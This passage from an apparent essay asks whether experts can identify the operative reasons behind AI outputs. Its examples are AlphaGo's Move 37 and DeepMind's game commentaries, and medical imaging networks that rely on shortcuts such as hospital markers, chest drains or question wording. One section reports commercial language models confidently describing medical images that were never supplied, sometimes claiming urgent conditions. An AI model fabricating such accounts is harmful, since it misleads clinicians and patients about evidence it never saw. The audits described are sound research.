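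The first paragraph gives the system's output and record. Once the hospital has run the trial, adding this paragraph to each letter takes almost no work, but the hospital must keep treating some patients with low scores for it to stay accurate. The patient also can't tell from it which result to question.

The second gives the specialist's independent reading. If he spends 20 minutes on each of 3,000 patients, the hospital needs 1,000 hours of his work a year, which it may have bought the system to avoid. The hospital also has to record his opinion before he sees the score, and print it even when he disagrees with the system. They would often disagree, so some refused patients would learn that a specialist would have treated them, and many of them would appeal. The hospital might be tempted to include his reading only when it supports the refusal, but then his agreement would no longer be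 evidence.

The third is a labelled conjecture about the system, and the work it takes depends on whether the hospital tests it. With a system that reads laboratory values, an engineer can change one number and run it again in minutes, if the supplier allows it. Several developers refused to give DeGrave and colleagues their models. Testing a system that reads images takes far more work. The audit by DeGrave and colleagues took ten generative models, and two dermatologists compared thousands of pairs of images. If the system relies on a combination of forty blood values, changing them one at a time may have almost no effect, and the hospital could pay for many tests without finding a reason to give.

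A hospital faces no penalty for leaving the conjecture untested, so a busy one could go on writing "he suspects" in every letter for years. It could prevent this by requiring specialists to drop any conjecture that nobody has tested within, say, three months. After a test, the last paragraph of the letter could read, "We ran the system again with healthy kidney results. Your estimate rose from 31 to 34 in 100, still below our cut-off of 40." The patient would then know that healthy kidneys alone would not have got her the treatment, and that she should check her other results.

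## Whether Go professionals found AlphaGo's reasons

Go professionals have been explaining a superhuman system's choices since March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. They had advantages that the hospital's specialist lacks: a Go position has no hidden facts, anyone can test a proposed continuation by playing it out, and DeepMind later showed three professionals some of the program's own estimates. If experts can find a system's operative reasons just by thinking hard about its output, these professionals should have been able to do so.

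### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. This is easiest in the corners and along the sides, because the edge of the board already encloses part of the area. Players number the lines from the nearest edge. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, repeat a saying that there is influence on the fourth line and territory on the third, but only defeat on the second. Influence is the effect stones have on the area around them, which may later become territory.

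A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre. Players usually play it against a stone on the third line. The opponent then tends to extend along that line and gets a strip of territory two points deep, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre.

In the second game, Lee had a white stone on the fourth line on the right side of the board. AlphaGo, playing Black, placed the game's 37th stone diagonally next to it on the fifth line. Extending along the fourth line would have given Lee a strip of territory three points deep. Over ten intersections, that strip is worth 30 points, compared with 20 for a strip two points deep. The 10-point difference is larger than the 7.5 points White received in this match for playing second.

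*Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written between the second and third games, puts Lee's stone at Q11 and AlphaGo's at P10. The blogger first thought P10 was a beginner's move because White could secure the whole right side by answering at Q10. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, thought P7 was a more normal move because it would support Black's stones in the lower right. Lee answered at P11, on the side towards the centre.

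### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol had better networks but the same main parts.

AlphaGo's policy network estimates, for every legal move, how likely a strong human is to play it. It learned from 30 million positions in games that people had played on an internet server, and it predicted the expert's next move 57 per cent of the time. AlphaGo's value network looks at a position and estimates who will win. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. Silver and Hassabis explain in *AlphaGo* (2016) that the policy network limits how many moves the program has to consider, and the value network means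 it doesn't have to search to the end of the game.

A tree search combines the two by simulating continuations many times over. At each turn in a simulation, it picks the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through move a, and P(a) is the policy network's probability for that move. n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look likely or that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, rough playout to the end of the game. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often.

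Invented numbers show how the search can come to choose a very unlikely move. Let results run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and let c be 1. A familiar move has a probability of 0.40 and an average result of 0.05. The search has tried it so often that its bonus is only about 0.001, for a total of 0.051. A strange move has a probability of 0.0001 and no tries, so its total is just its bonus, 0.0001 × √N. This exceeds 0.051 once N passes about 260,000, and the search then tries the strange move for the first time. If the simulations through it average 0.08, the search will keep returning to it, and with enough time it will become the most-tried move. If they average −0.10, the search will rarely try it again.

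Something like this apparently happened with Move 37. On the rest day after the game, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that the move had been "on the edge of AlphaGo's search" until the program's analysis ranked it higher.

He also passed on a figure from David Silver, who led the project and had looked up the move in AlphaGo's records. The figure, one in ten thousand, was the estimated probability that a human would play there, according to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), which reports a conversation with Silver. This probability is the P in the formula. Many accounts misquote it as AlphaGo's chance of winning, or as the odds that the move was any good.

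Silver read the figure from the program's records, so it isn't a reconstruction. But it explains only why everyone was surprised, and it counted against the move in the search. Q favoured the move because the positions that followed it scored well with the value network and in the playouts. As far as the published design shows, that is why AlphaGo played P10. This explanation leaves out what those positions had in common that made them score well, which is what a Go player would most like to know.

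### From "a mistake" to "beautiful"

When the move appeared, Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board, then moved it because he assumed somebody had transmitted the move wrongly. One of the two English commentators called the move very strange, and the other said, "I thought it was a mistake." Lee, who had left the room, took about 15 minutes to reply.

Fan Hui had advised DeepMind and played AlphaGo many times in the five months since his own defeat. He found the move odd too, but he said that after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. "It's not a human move," he said, and he kept calling it beautiful.

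AlphaGo won some three hours later, and players began to talk about the move differently. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player had heard that Gu Li, a former world champion, and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and rated it well below the highest professional level. He wondered whether it was the shoulder hit. Another player answered that Gu Li and the others might have to re-evaluate their criticism. The report about Gu Li is second-hand, but the reply shows that the win prompted the change, since nobody in the exchange had found a new continuation.

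In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, Kierulf (2016) gave a more specific reason the same day. At move 15, AlphaGo had threatened to cut between two of Lee's stones, much earlier than professionals usually do. Kierulf thought the "creative shoulder hit of 37" made that early move work, and he noted that AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory there. A player can at least examine this claim on the board. But the 10 points come from the end of the game, 174 moves after move 37, and Lee's choices helped determine them.

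Fan can't have based his judgment on the result, since the game wasn't over. He may well have based it on the player. He knew that AlphaGo had chosen the move, and he might not have spent ten seconds looking for a connection if a beginner had played it. His reason could also fit many other moves, because any stone worth defending works with some of the stones already there. For those who changed their minds after the game, the result probably explains much of the change, as experiments on hindsight would suggest.

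AlphaGo's win shouldn't have changed observers' opinions of the shoulder hit much. Suppose an observer thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the move was good. If AlphaGo would beat Lee 75 per cent of the time after a good move and 70 per cent of the time after a slightly bad one, the win should raise that estimate only to about 21 per cent.

The experts also disagreed about why AlphaGo had won. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) quotes the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk, who blamed mistakes Lee made in overtime, when he had a minute for each move. Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves. Other commentators hadn't found a real error by Lee. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said AlphaGo had been confident from about halfway, but the American Go E-Journal reported that the professional commentators could not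 tell who was ahead.

AlphaGo's strength over many games was a better reason to change one's mind. If a player keeps beating the best humans, a strange move by that player is more likely to be good than the same move by a weaker player. But this argument applies to all of AlphaGo's moves, including the one that lost it the fourth game. People who rely on it are also tempted to find depth in every move. On the same forum, an experienced amateur asked about a corner move that another player had called poor. He worked out how the move might weaken an attack Lee could make much later on the left side. He had no way to check whether this was the reason for it, but wrote that if it was, AlphaGo was a genius, "or am I reading too much into it?"

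### KataGo's verdict

Later programs have made it possible to check the move, but not AlphaGo's reasons for it. KataGo, the open-source program that supplied the win rates for the test of atari and sente, is stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would make one other exchange first and then play the same move.

KataGo's main developer has since reported that a recent network gives Move 37 a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. The program's evaluation of the game hardly changes during Move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about as good. Another person who ran the position through KataGo found that it rated Move 37 very good but not the best available. The commentators who suspected a mistake were therefore wrong, but the popular story that the move turned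 the game is also wrong.

The 25 per cent and the one in ten thousand measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that programs have changed their assessment of the move. AlphaGo's policy network had learned to predict what humans would play, whereas KataGo's learned from games against itself to predict what its own search would choose. AlphaGo had to search past a low first estimate, while KataGo's network proposes the move at once. KataGo's agreement is good evidence that the move is sound, but much weaker evidence of why AlphaGo played it.

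The developer also doubts that anyone can explain the move properly in words. It involves no critical tactics, and the plausible continuations are easy to see, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals in 2016 did not have the intuition that such an exchange could be good there. Those who have it now probably got it from practising with programs and against people who had practised with them. The developer thinks most of the explanations on offer merely stop people from being curious. This is the informal opinion of one strong amateur player, but few people have spent as long studying these programs' play.

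In another game, AlphaGo made an exchange that strengthened White's stones and improved Black's potential. Players usually avoid such exchanges, which "pay a definite price for uncertain profit", and Baker and Fan explain the choice by AlphaGo's judgment of risk and reward. The same could be said of Move 37, which gave White a firmer right side and Black influence in the centre. The explanation is true and names considerations that favour the move, but it would also be true of many bad shoulder hits. A student who took it as a rule would attack every fourth-line stone and lose a lot of territory. The specialist's explanation, "poor kidney function", had the same weakness.

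### What the official commentators could see

In September 2016 DeepMind published commentaries on all five games of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol and on three games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Fan Hui wrote them with help from Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, notes that the commentaries include AlphaGo's assessments during play.

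Gu Li, Zhou and Fan could see more than the specialist can. They had AlphaGo's win rate at various moments and the continuation it predicted for some positions, but not the rest of its search. In the third self-play game, Gu Li and Zhou felt two moves were good but could not calculate why. Fan believed AlphaGo had calculated them deeply, but added that "sadly we cannot see its internal variations."

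The data were enough to check some of what people had said about the program. In *Renewal*, his commentary on the fifth game, Fan looks at a move that Lee could have played instead of his 43rd. Nearly all the published commentaries confidently had AlphaGo answering it with an aggressive double turn around Lee's stones, but the records showed that AlphaGo had planned a plain extension. Fan allows that it might have changed course if the position had arisen.

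Later in that game, AlphaGo made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that left a group of its stones dead. The commentators thought it looked like another blunder of the kind that had lost AlphaGo the fourth game, but its win rate had barely moved. Fan then noticed that the dead stones helped AlphaGo's next move, at the bottom of the board. Lee could have refuted that move earlier, but the new stones on the left stopped the refutation from working. Fan writes that this "may have been the compensation" for the sacrifice, although he still calls the exchange foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move. He is right to hedge, because although the connection between the two areas is real, AlphaGo may have evaluated the loss of the group as acceptable on some other basis.

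The table adds three more checks from the same game, two of which came out in the professionals' favour:

| Moment | What professionals thought | What AlphaGo's data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Game 5, a turn that Lee could have played instead of his move 21 | Lee should turn | The same |
| Game 5, AlphaGo's reply to an alternative 43rd move | An aggressive double turn | A plain extension |
| Game 5, AlphaGo's move 58 | A blunder | Win rate almost unchanged |
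| Game 5, Lee's move 69 | Some thought it went too deep | It would have played the same move |
| Game 5, Lee's move 143 | Too passive | The same, though Lee was losing anyway |

These cases can't give a success rate, because Fan chose which moments to write about and surprises make better reading. In both cases where the professionals and the program agreed, the question was what Lee should have done, which an expert can answer correctly without knowing anything about AlphaGo. The double turn and the dead group are closer to what the specialist attempts, because there the experts attributed a plan or an error to the program itself. They were wrong about the plan and, by the program's estimate, about the error.

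Nobody ran a check of this kind on White's 40th move in the same game. Fan writes that it surpassed the commentators' imagination, "but having seen it, we all agreed it was the right one". He explains that it loosely joins the groups on the left and right, limits Black at the top and begins to enclose the centre. This account is attractive and may well be correct. A fair test of the professionals' agreement would have mixed AlphaGo's moves with invented ones that looked just as strange, to see whether the professionals admired those too.

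### A one-sided game at 51.5 per cent

The third self-play game is the most revealing because the commentary records what the masters thought before they heard the program's estimate. After move 83, Gu Li and Zhou thought White was far ahead and called the game "totally one-sided", with White playing lightly and Black being dragged around the board. Fan reports in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* that the program gave White a win rate of 51.5 per cent, and that the two masters sighed deeply when he told them.

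A win rate is an average over the positions that the program expects good play by both sides to reach, as a contributor to another forum thread, *Was the ear-reddening move a divine move?*, explains. The value network learned to evaluate such positions from the program's games against itself, so 51.5 per cent means the game is nearly even between two equally strong players.

Fan then analyses the position again and observes that Black has a fair amount of territory. White has great potential in the centre, he says, but nobody knows how much of it will become profit, and White's corner is not completely safe. These points are sensible, and all were already true when the masters called the game one-sided. If the program had given White an 80 per cent chance of winning, the commentary could have kept its remarks about lightness and dragging and left out the corner.

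The same experts therefore had good reasons for two very different verdicts on the same position, and the number determined which reasons went into the analysis. The specialist who reads a record after seeing 0.31 is in the same situation, except that Gu Li and Zhou had formed their own opinion before they saw the number, so they found out that they disagreed with it. They drew a lesson from this, telling Fan that professionals often feel sure of a huge advantage and then find it gone after a few soft moves.

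Everyone involved treated the program's figure as correct, which was reasonable, but it may have been wrong. White won, but a single game can't settle which view was nearer the truth. If the masters' impression amounted to an 80 per cent chance for White, White's win was only about 1.6 times as likely on their view as on AlphaGo's. The estimates later moved to 56 per cent for Black by move 106 and then, after an unexpected move, to 65 per cent for White.

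### The explanation of move 136

The unexpected move was White's 136th. Black had just jumped between White's stones in the middle and those on the right, and had a 53 per cent win rate. White's reply seemed to give away points. The win rate then began to shift, as though neither side's search had foreseen the move. Fan, Gu Li and Zhou wanted to know what the move was for, and why Black had not answered by pushing through and cutting White's position in two.

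AlphaGo's predicted continuation for the cut ran for 69 moves and ended in a narrow win for White. Gu Li and Zhou went through it and found every move reasonable. This is about as close as the commentary comes to a reason that actually drove AlphaGo's judgment, because the line came from the program and predicted a loss for Black.

The professionals had to work out the purpose of move 136 by studying variations. They looked first at other ways for Black to continue after the cut. In the most important variation, White ended by connecting the left side to the right, which also saved three endangered stones. If White had not already played 136, Black could have interrupted this sequence with an atari (a threat to capture) and come out with more points. Move 136 therefore prevented that interruption in advance.

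After several hours, the professionals thought they finally understood the move. Then Zhou saw a flaw. Midway through the line, Black could threaten to cut, and White had to answer. After that exchange, nothing could save the three stones. The professionals looked many times for another way for White and found none.

The explanation worked once the professionals considered that White might not be losing even if the three stones died. When they tried this, they found that White could still use the doomed stones to make threats and gain a lot in the centre, so capturing them was bad for Black.

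This is highly skilled work, and Go made it possible because Zhou could refute the explanation by placing a single stone, and his colleagues could see that he was right. The specialist has no comparable way to find out whether "poor kidney function" is the wrong explanation for a score.

But when the first explanation failed, the three professionals did not conclude that move 136 was bad. The first explanation was that White's moves worked because the three stones lived, and the second was that they worked although the stones died. This was reasonable, since the win rate had swung towards White, but it means that the professionals' confidence came from the program and not from the line they were explaining. The second explanation is also incomplete, because Fan shows that White does well after the three stones die but doesn't go back and ask what move 136 contributes in that case.

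In the next paragraph of the commentary, Fan treats the professionals' discovery as the program's motive, writing that Black chose a different move at 139 "in light of the above variation." He and his colleagues had just put that variation together, and he cites no data to show that AlphaGo had considered it. It may have, since a search that can produce a plausible line of 69 moves could easily have found Zhou's threat and the answer to it. But the search could also have rejected the cut for the reason in its own predicted line, without ever reaching the position that took the professionals so long.

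### Whether any move can be made to work

Earlier in the same commentary, Fan is puzzled by White's 36th move, a wedge between two black stones. Players generally avoid this move when the chase it starts across the board would go badly for them. Zhou gives one continuation and Gu Li gives another, in which White captures a stone and Black is also doing fine. Fan concludes that in Go, "no matter the move, there is some way to make it work!"

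If strong players can find a line of play that supports any move, then finding one for a move by AlphaGo doesn't show that the move is good, let alone why the program played it.

The commentary shows that Fan was exaggerating, since the three professionals did not find a way to make everything work. They could not reach a definite conclusion about White's 20th move, the first to catch their attention. Zhou said of the 34th, "If it were me, I would have extended." Fan writes that White's 126th move certainly loses territory and "must be called a mistake".

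That last verdict tests how well they understood the program, because AlphaGo does not count points as a professional does. Its value network estimates who will win, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 20. A move can therefore lose territory without being a mistake by AlphaGo's measure. Black's win rate was 56 per cent twenty moves before this one and 53 per cent seven moves after it, so if White's move did any damage, something else made up for it. Fan suggests that AlphaGo may like the clearest continuations, and says that a later bad move by Black probably reflects desperation. A losing human often plays a wild move out of desperation, but a program that estimates only who will win has little basis for choosing among moves that all seem to lose.

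The professionals' readings of the board are the best part of the record. They found lines that other players can check, rejected some that failed, and learned new things about Go. This is enough for anyone who only wants a good reason for each move, since the lines justify the moves whether or not AlphaGo searched them. The record contains much less evidence of AlphaGo's own reasons. The professionals could tell that a variation was AlphaGo's only where DeepMind had given them the program's own, as with the 69 moves after the cut. In the other cases, they could not have distinguished a sound variation of their own from one that AlphaGo had relied on.

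One could try to separate the two with the method Chen and colleagues used on atari, which compares pairs of positions that differ by a single stone. If move 136 served to prevent Black's atari, a version of AlphaGo should be much less likely to play it once an extra stone elsewhere makes that atari harmless. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders cannot run this test. They could run it on KataGo, but as with Move 37, they would learn about KataGo rather than AlphaGo.

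### Playing the moves without the reasons

Professionals copied AlphaGo's moves before they had explanations for them. The best-known case is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner that the opponent has only begun to claim. Players had considered the textbook sequence bad in the opening because it gives the opponent too much influence. Baker and Fan point out that AlphaGo leaves out the last few exchanges of that sequence, so it takes the corner and gives the opponent only moderate influence. This explanation is better than most because it identifies the stones that make the difference, and a player could act on it.

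Professionals still found it hard to use AlphaGo's moves. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that they were trying the invasion and other unfamiliar moves in tournaments, even though nobody fully understood how some of them led to victory. These experiments had not produced consistent wins, perhaps because players didn't know how to follow them up. Similarly, the grandmaster who chose AlphaZero's move missed the queen move that went with it. KataGo's developer thinks the new openings have mattered less to human play than having a program that quickly and reliably points out players' errors.

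Some professionals have looked for a general theory of how the programs play, rather than reasons for single moves. According to a contributor to the forum thread *O Meien on AlphaGo*, Japanese professionals tend to think that the programs try early on to make the opponent overconcentrated, with too many stones guarding too little. If so, a program should attack at close quarters even where the opponent is strong, sometimes with shoulder hits. The contributor gave Leela Zero, a program that had learned without human games, a position in which AlphaGo had approached a corner that human players would have left alone. Leela Zero chose the same move, and the only two alternatives it considered were close by. Such a theory can be tested on other positions, which makes it more valuable than an explanation of one move. But it describes what the programs tend to do, and two programs could share the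 tendency for different reasons.

In 2017, Lian Xiao, who held two of the biggest Chinese titles, partnered with AlphaGo at a DeepMind event in Wuzhen. They played Gu Li, who was also paired with AlphaGo, and in each pair the human and the program took turns to move. Lian had wanted to understand how AlphaGo chose its moves, but he later suspected that he had kept playing his own ideas and steered the program towards his way of thinking.

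## Whether clinicians find the reasons behind AI findings

Researchers who study medical AI can often run the system themselves, alter its input and see what its output depended on, which outsiders could not do with AlphaGo. They can then compare the system's actual reason with the one a clinician would probably have given. The comparison is indirect, because these researchers seldom asked clinicians to explain a system's output. But doctors learn standard signs of pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and it seems safe to assume that they would have cited those signs.

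### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. They copied the design of CheXNet, which its developers had presented as matching radiologists, but did not compare their own network with radiologists. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data (guessing would score 0.50).

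The network also did worse on each home hospital separately than on the two combined, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. This is because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent of NIH's. About nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861.

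Networks can easily learn such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

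Zech and colleagues tested whether networks use differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 per cent of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the home hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
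|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network performed better on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on those from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the last column is imprecise, but this is the pattern one would expect if the network was using the hospital as a shortcut.

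A radiologist explaining a high score at Mount Sinai would have looked for a hazy patch in the lung. He might have been right about the patient and partly right about the network, which could still tell sick patients from healthy ones within a single hospital. But he would have had no reason to mention the hospital. The experiment compares networks across thousands of patients, so it cannot show how much of one patient's score came from her lungs and how much from her hospital.

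Experts can overlook even crude differences of this kind. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they reviewed the images by hand.

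### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

The same problem was worse in AI developed to detect COVID-19. Many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way to see what the networks would learn. The X-rays of infected patients came from scientific papers and websites, and those of uninfected patients came from NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

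DeGrave and colleagues then altered the X-rays. In one experiment, they swapped the markers that show which side of the body is which between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. This multiplied the uninfected patient's predicted odds of having COVID-19 by about a million and divided the infected patient's odds by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. In another patient's X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the infected group, raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

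DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to make uninfected patients' X-rays look like infected patients'. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers and borders. A radiologist who explained the networks' COVID-19 findings by cloudy lungs would therefore have been partly right, though no radiologist would have cited the shape of a letter. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

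The team audited hundreds of models. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Joseph Janizek says that changing a model's architecture made little difference, but changing its data made a large one. The audit did not compare the models with radiologists, so it does not show that any model outperformed experts.

It also complicates the view that a hospital owes patients only reliability. Reliability is usually checked by testing a system at other hospitals, but some shortcuts work in every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. A network could use either as a proxy for the disease if infection rates differed by sex or beam direction.

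Chest drains are a clearer example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting one of these tubes to let the trapped air out, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that relies on the tube will perform well wherever doctors treat collapsed lungs, but it will tend to miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

### Whether newer models still use shortcuts

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that an older network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when the X-ray showed a drain and 0.770 when it did not. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and radiology reports. MedCLIP's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

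The gap is much smaller, though the researchers still saw signs of the shortcut. In the network's later layers, confidence developed differently for patients with and without drains, as it had in earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts. But their data were poor. Three of the five images they chose to inspect contained a drain that the labels had missed, and another image in their chest X-ray collections showed a skull.

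A model can also use one disease as a shortcut for detecting another. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add a single disease, such as a lung mass, to X-rays with no abnormal findings. All four existing models they tested changed their scores for other diseases. Even the least affected model, Ark+, raised its scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentiles when the researchers added a mass. The researchers think the models had learned that people with one disease tend to have others.

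Two radiology readers judged 93 per cent of the edited images realistic. But the generator often enlarged the heart without being instructed to, so some of the changed scores may have been correct. When the researchers trained a new model on both edited and real images, most of the effect disappeared.

Clinicians would find this shortcut especially hard to notice. Suppose a model gives a patient a high pneumonia score because she has a lung mass. The radiologist looks for pneumonia near the mass and finds some haze, which is unsurprising because lung cancer often leads to pneumonia. He would know to reject a metal token as a reason for the score, but haze is a medically plausible reason, so his medical knowledge would not lead him to doubt it, even though the model was responding to the mass.

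Performance at new hospitals remains uneven. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven common network designs on each of four public collections of X-rays. Tested on the collection they were trained on, the networks had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.94. Networks trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital did little better than chance on X-rays from Stanford, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, while those trained on NIH X-rays scored between 0.72 and 0.90 on a Spanish collection. Two radiologists disagreed with many of the public labels, which could explain some of the losses, but probably not the drop between Boston and Stanford, since the same software labelled both collections.

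These were older designs. Many tools in pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from slides of tissue, now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained to represent slides in general. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every model it evaluated strongly represented the hospital that had prepared the slide. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), researchers could identify the hospital from the internal activity of all but one of these models with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy.

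*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that this does not prove that the models use the hospital to make a diagnosis. The probes of Go programs had the same limitation. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models use this information. They built diagnostic classifiers on top of six foundation models, using slides from two hospitals at a time. They progressively strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides, while keeping the two unrelated in the test slides. Accuracy generally fell as the link in the training slides grew stronger, so the classifiers must have been relying on it. A standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals made matters worse in 34 of 48 comparisons.

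Carretero and colleagues created the link on purpose, so they show that current models will use this shortcut when it is present in the data, but not that products in hospitals do. Two of the six models, both trained on text as well as images, were less prone to it than the others. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found that pathology foundation models are consistently more robust than older networks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training made every model tested less sensitive to which hospital an image came from, with only small losses in the ability to distinguish diseases.

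A hospital that receives the most serious cases will have sicker patients, so a model that relies on which hospital a patient attended may be using real medical information. Removing every trace of the hospital may therefore be undesirable, but a clinician's explanation of the finding would still leave the hospital out.

### The right answer without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from a large collection of questions about chest X-rays and trained a small language model on the questions and answers alone. On new questions from the same collection, the model beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The reasons for its answers cannot have been in the X-rays, because it was given none, yet it wrote explanations describing what they supposedly showed. Some of these explanations were indistinguishable from those that came with the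 correct answers.

Such a model must be relying on the wording of the questions and on patterns in how people wrote them. Suppose a radiologist sees one of its correct answers, "fluid around the left lung", next to the X-ray, which the model was never given. She will find the fluid and wrongly conclude that the model based its answer on it. The model outperformed experts only on this test and would be useless for reading an actual X-ray. But its success shows that a model can score highly, and an expert can explain its answers convincingly, even when the model had no access to the evidence that the explanation cites.

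Asadi and colleagues found a related problem in large commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, when they asked about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time. Four leading models also kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on six standard tests when the researchers withheld the images. When Gemini 3 Pro described medical images that did not exist, it often reported urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. Newer models may do better, but the same test would work on them. If a system gives much the same answers with and without the image, no reason a clinician finds in the image can explain those answers.

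### Findings for which experts had no reason

Sometimes clinicians can suggest no reason for a finding, as when networks learned to tell men's retinas from women's. The best-known example is *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), which Judy Gichoya and her co-authors published in *The Lancet Digital Health* the following year. The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays the networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, clearly outperforming radiologists, who know of no sign that would let them do the same.

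The researchers tested several explanations that a doctor might suggest for how the networks predicted race from medical images. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. In mammograms, breast density predicted race no better than disease did. The networks also predicted race well from cropped images and from images filtered so heavily that a person could not tell they were X-rays. The tests ruled out each suggestion as a full explanation but did not show what the networks were using.

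In 2024 William Lotter found that the way technicians took and processed chest X-rays influenced neural networks' predictions of patients' race. Anyone who had attributed the predictions to bone or body shape would have missed this. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that age, sex and race can act as unintended predictors of disease, sometimes through cues not obvious to people. A network can therefore use race in a diagnosis even if no one reading the image can tell.

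Scans that doctors reported as clear offer a different test, because the patient's later diagnosis shows whether the AI was right to flag them. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* describes a model that detected the infection better than human readers. Radiologists had originally marked 38 X-rays from patients with positive laboratory tests as normal, and the model flagged 17 of them. Most of the radiologists in the study also saw nothing wrong with these X-rays. The model may have detected faint signs of disease, but DeGrave's audit is a reason to rule out a shortcut before concluding that.

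Radiologists can review an old scan knowing where a cancer later appeared. Kristina Lång and colleagues did this in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), using the last screening mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose cancers were found between screening rounds. An AI system gave its highest risk score to 143 of them. Two breast radiologists then reviewed the images and found at least minimal signs of cancer in 96 of the 143. In the other 47, about a third, they saw nothing even with hindsight. The system had marked the correct place in 83 cases.

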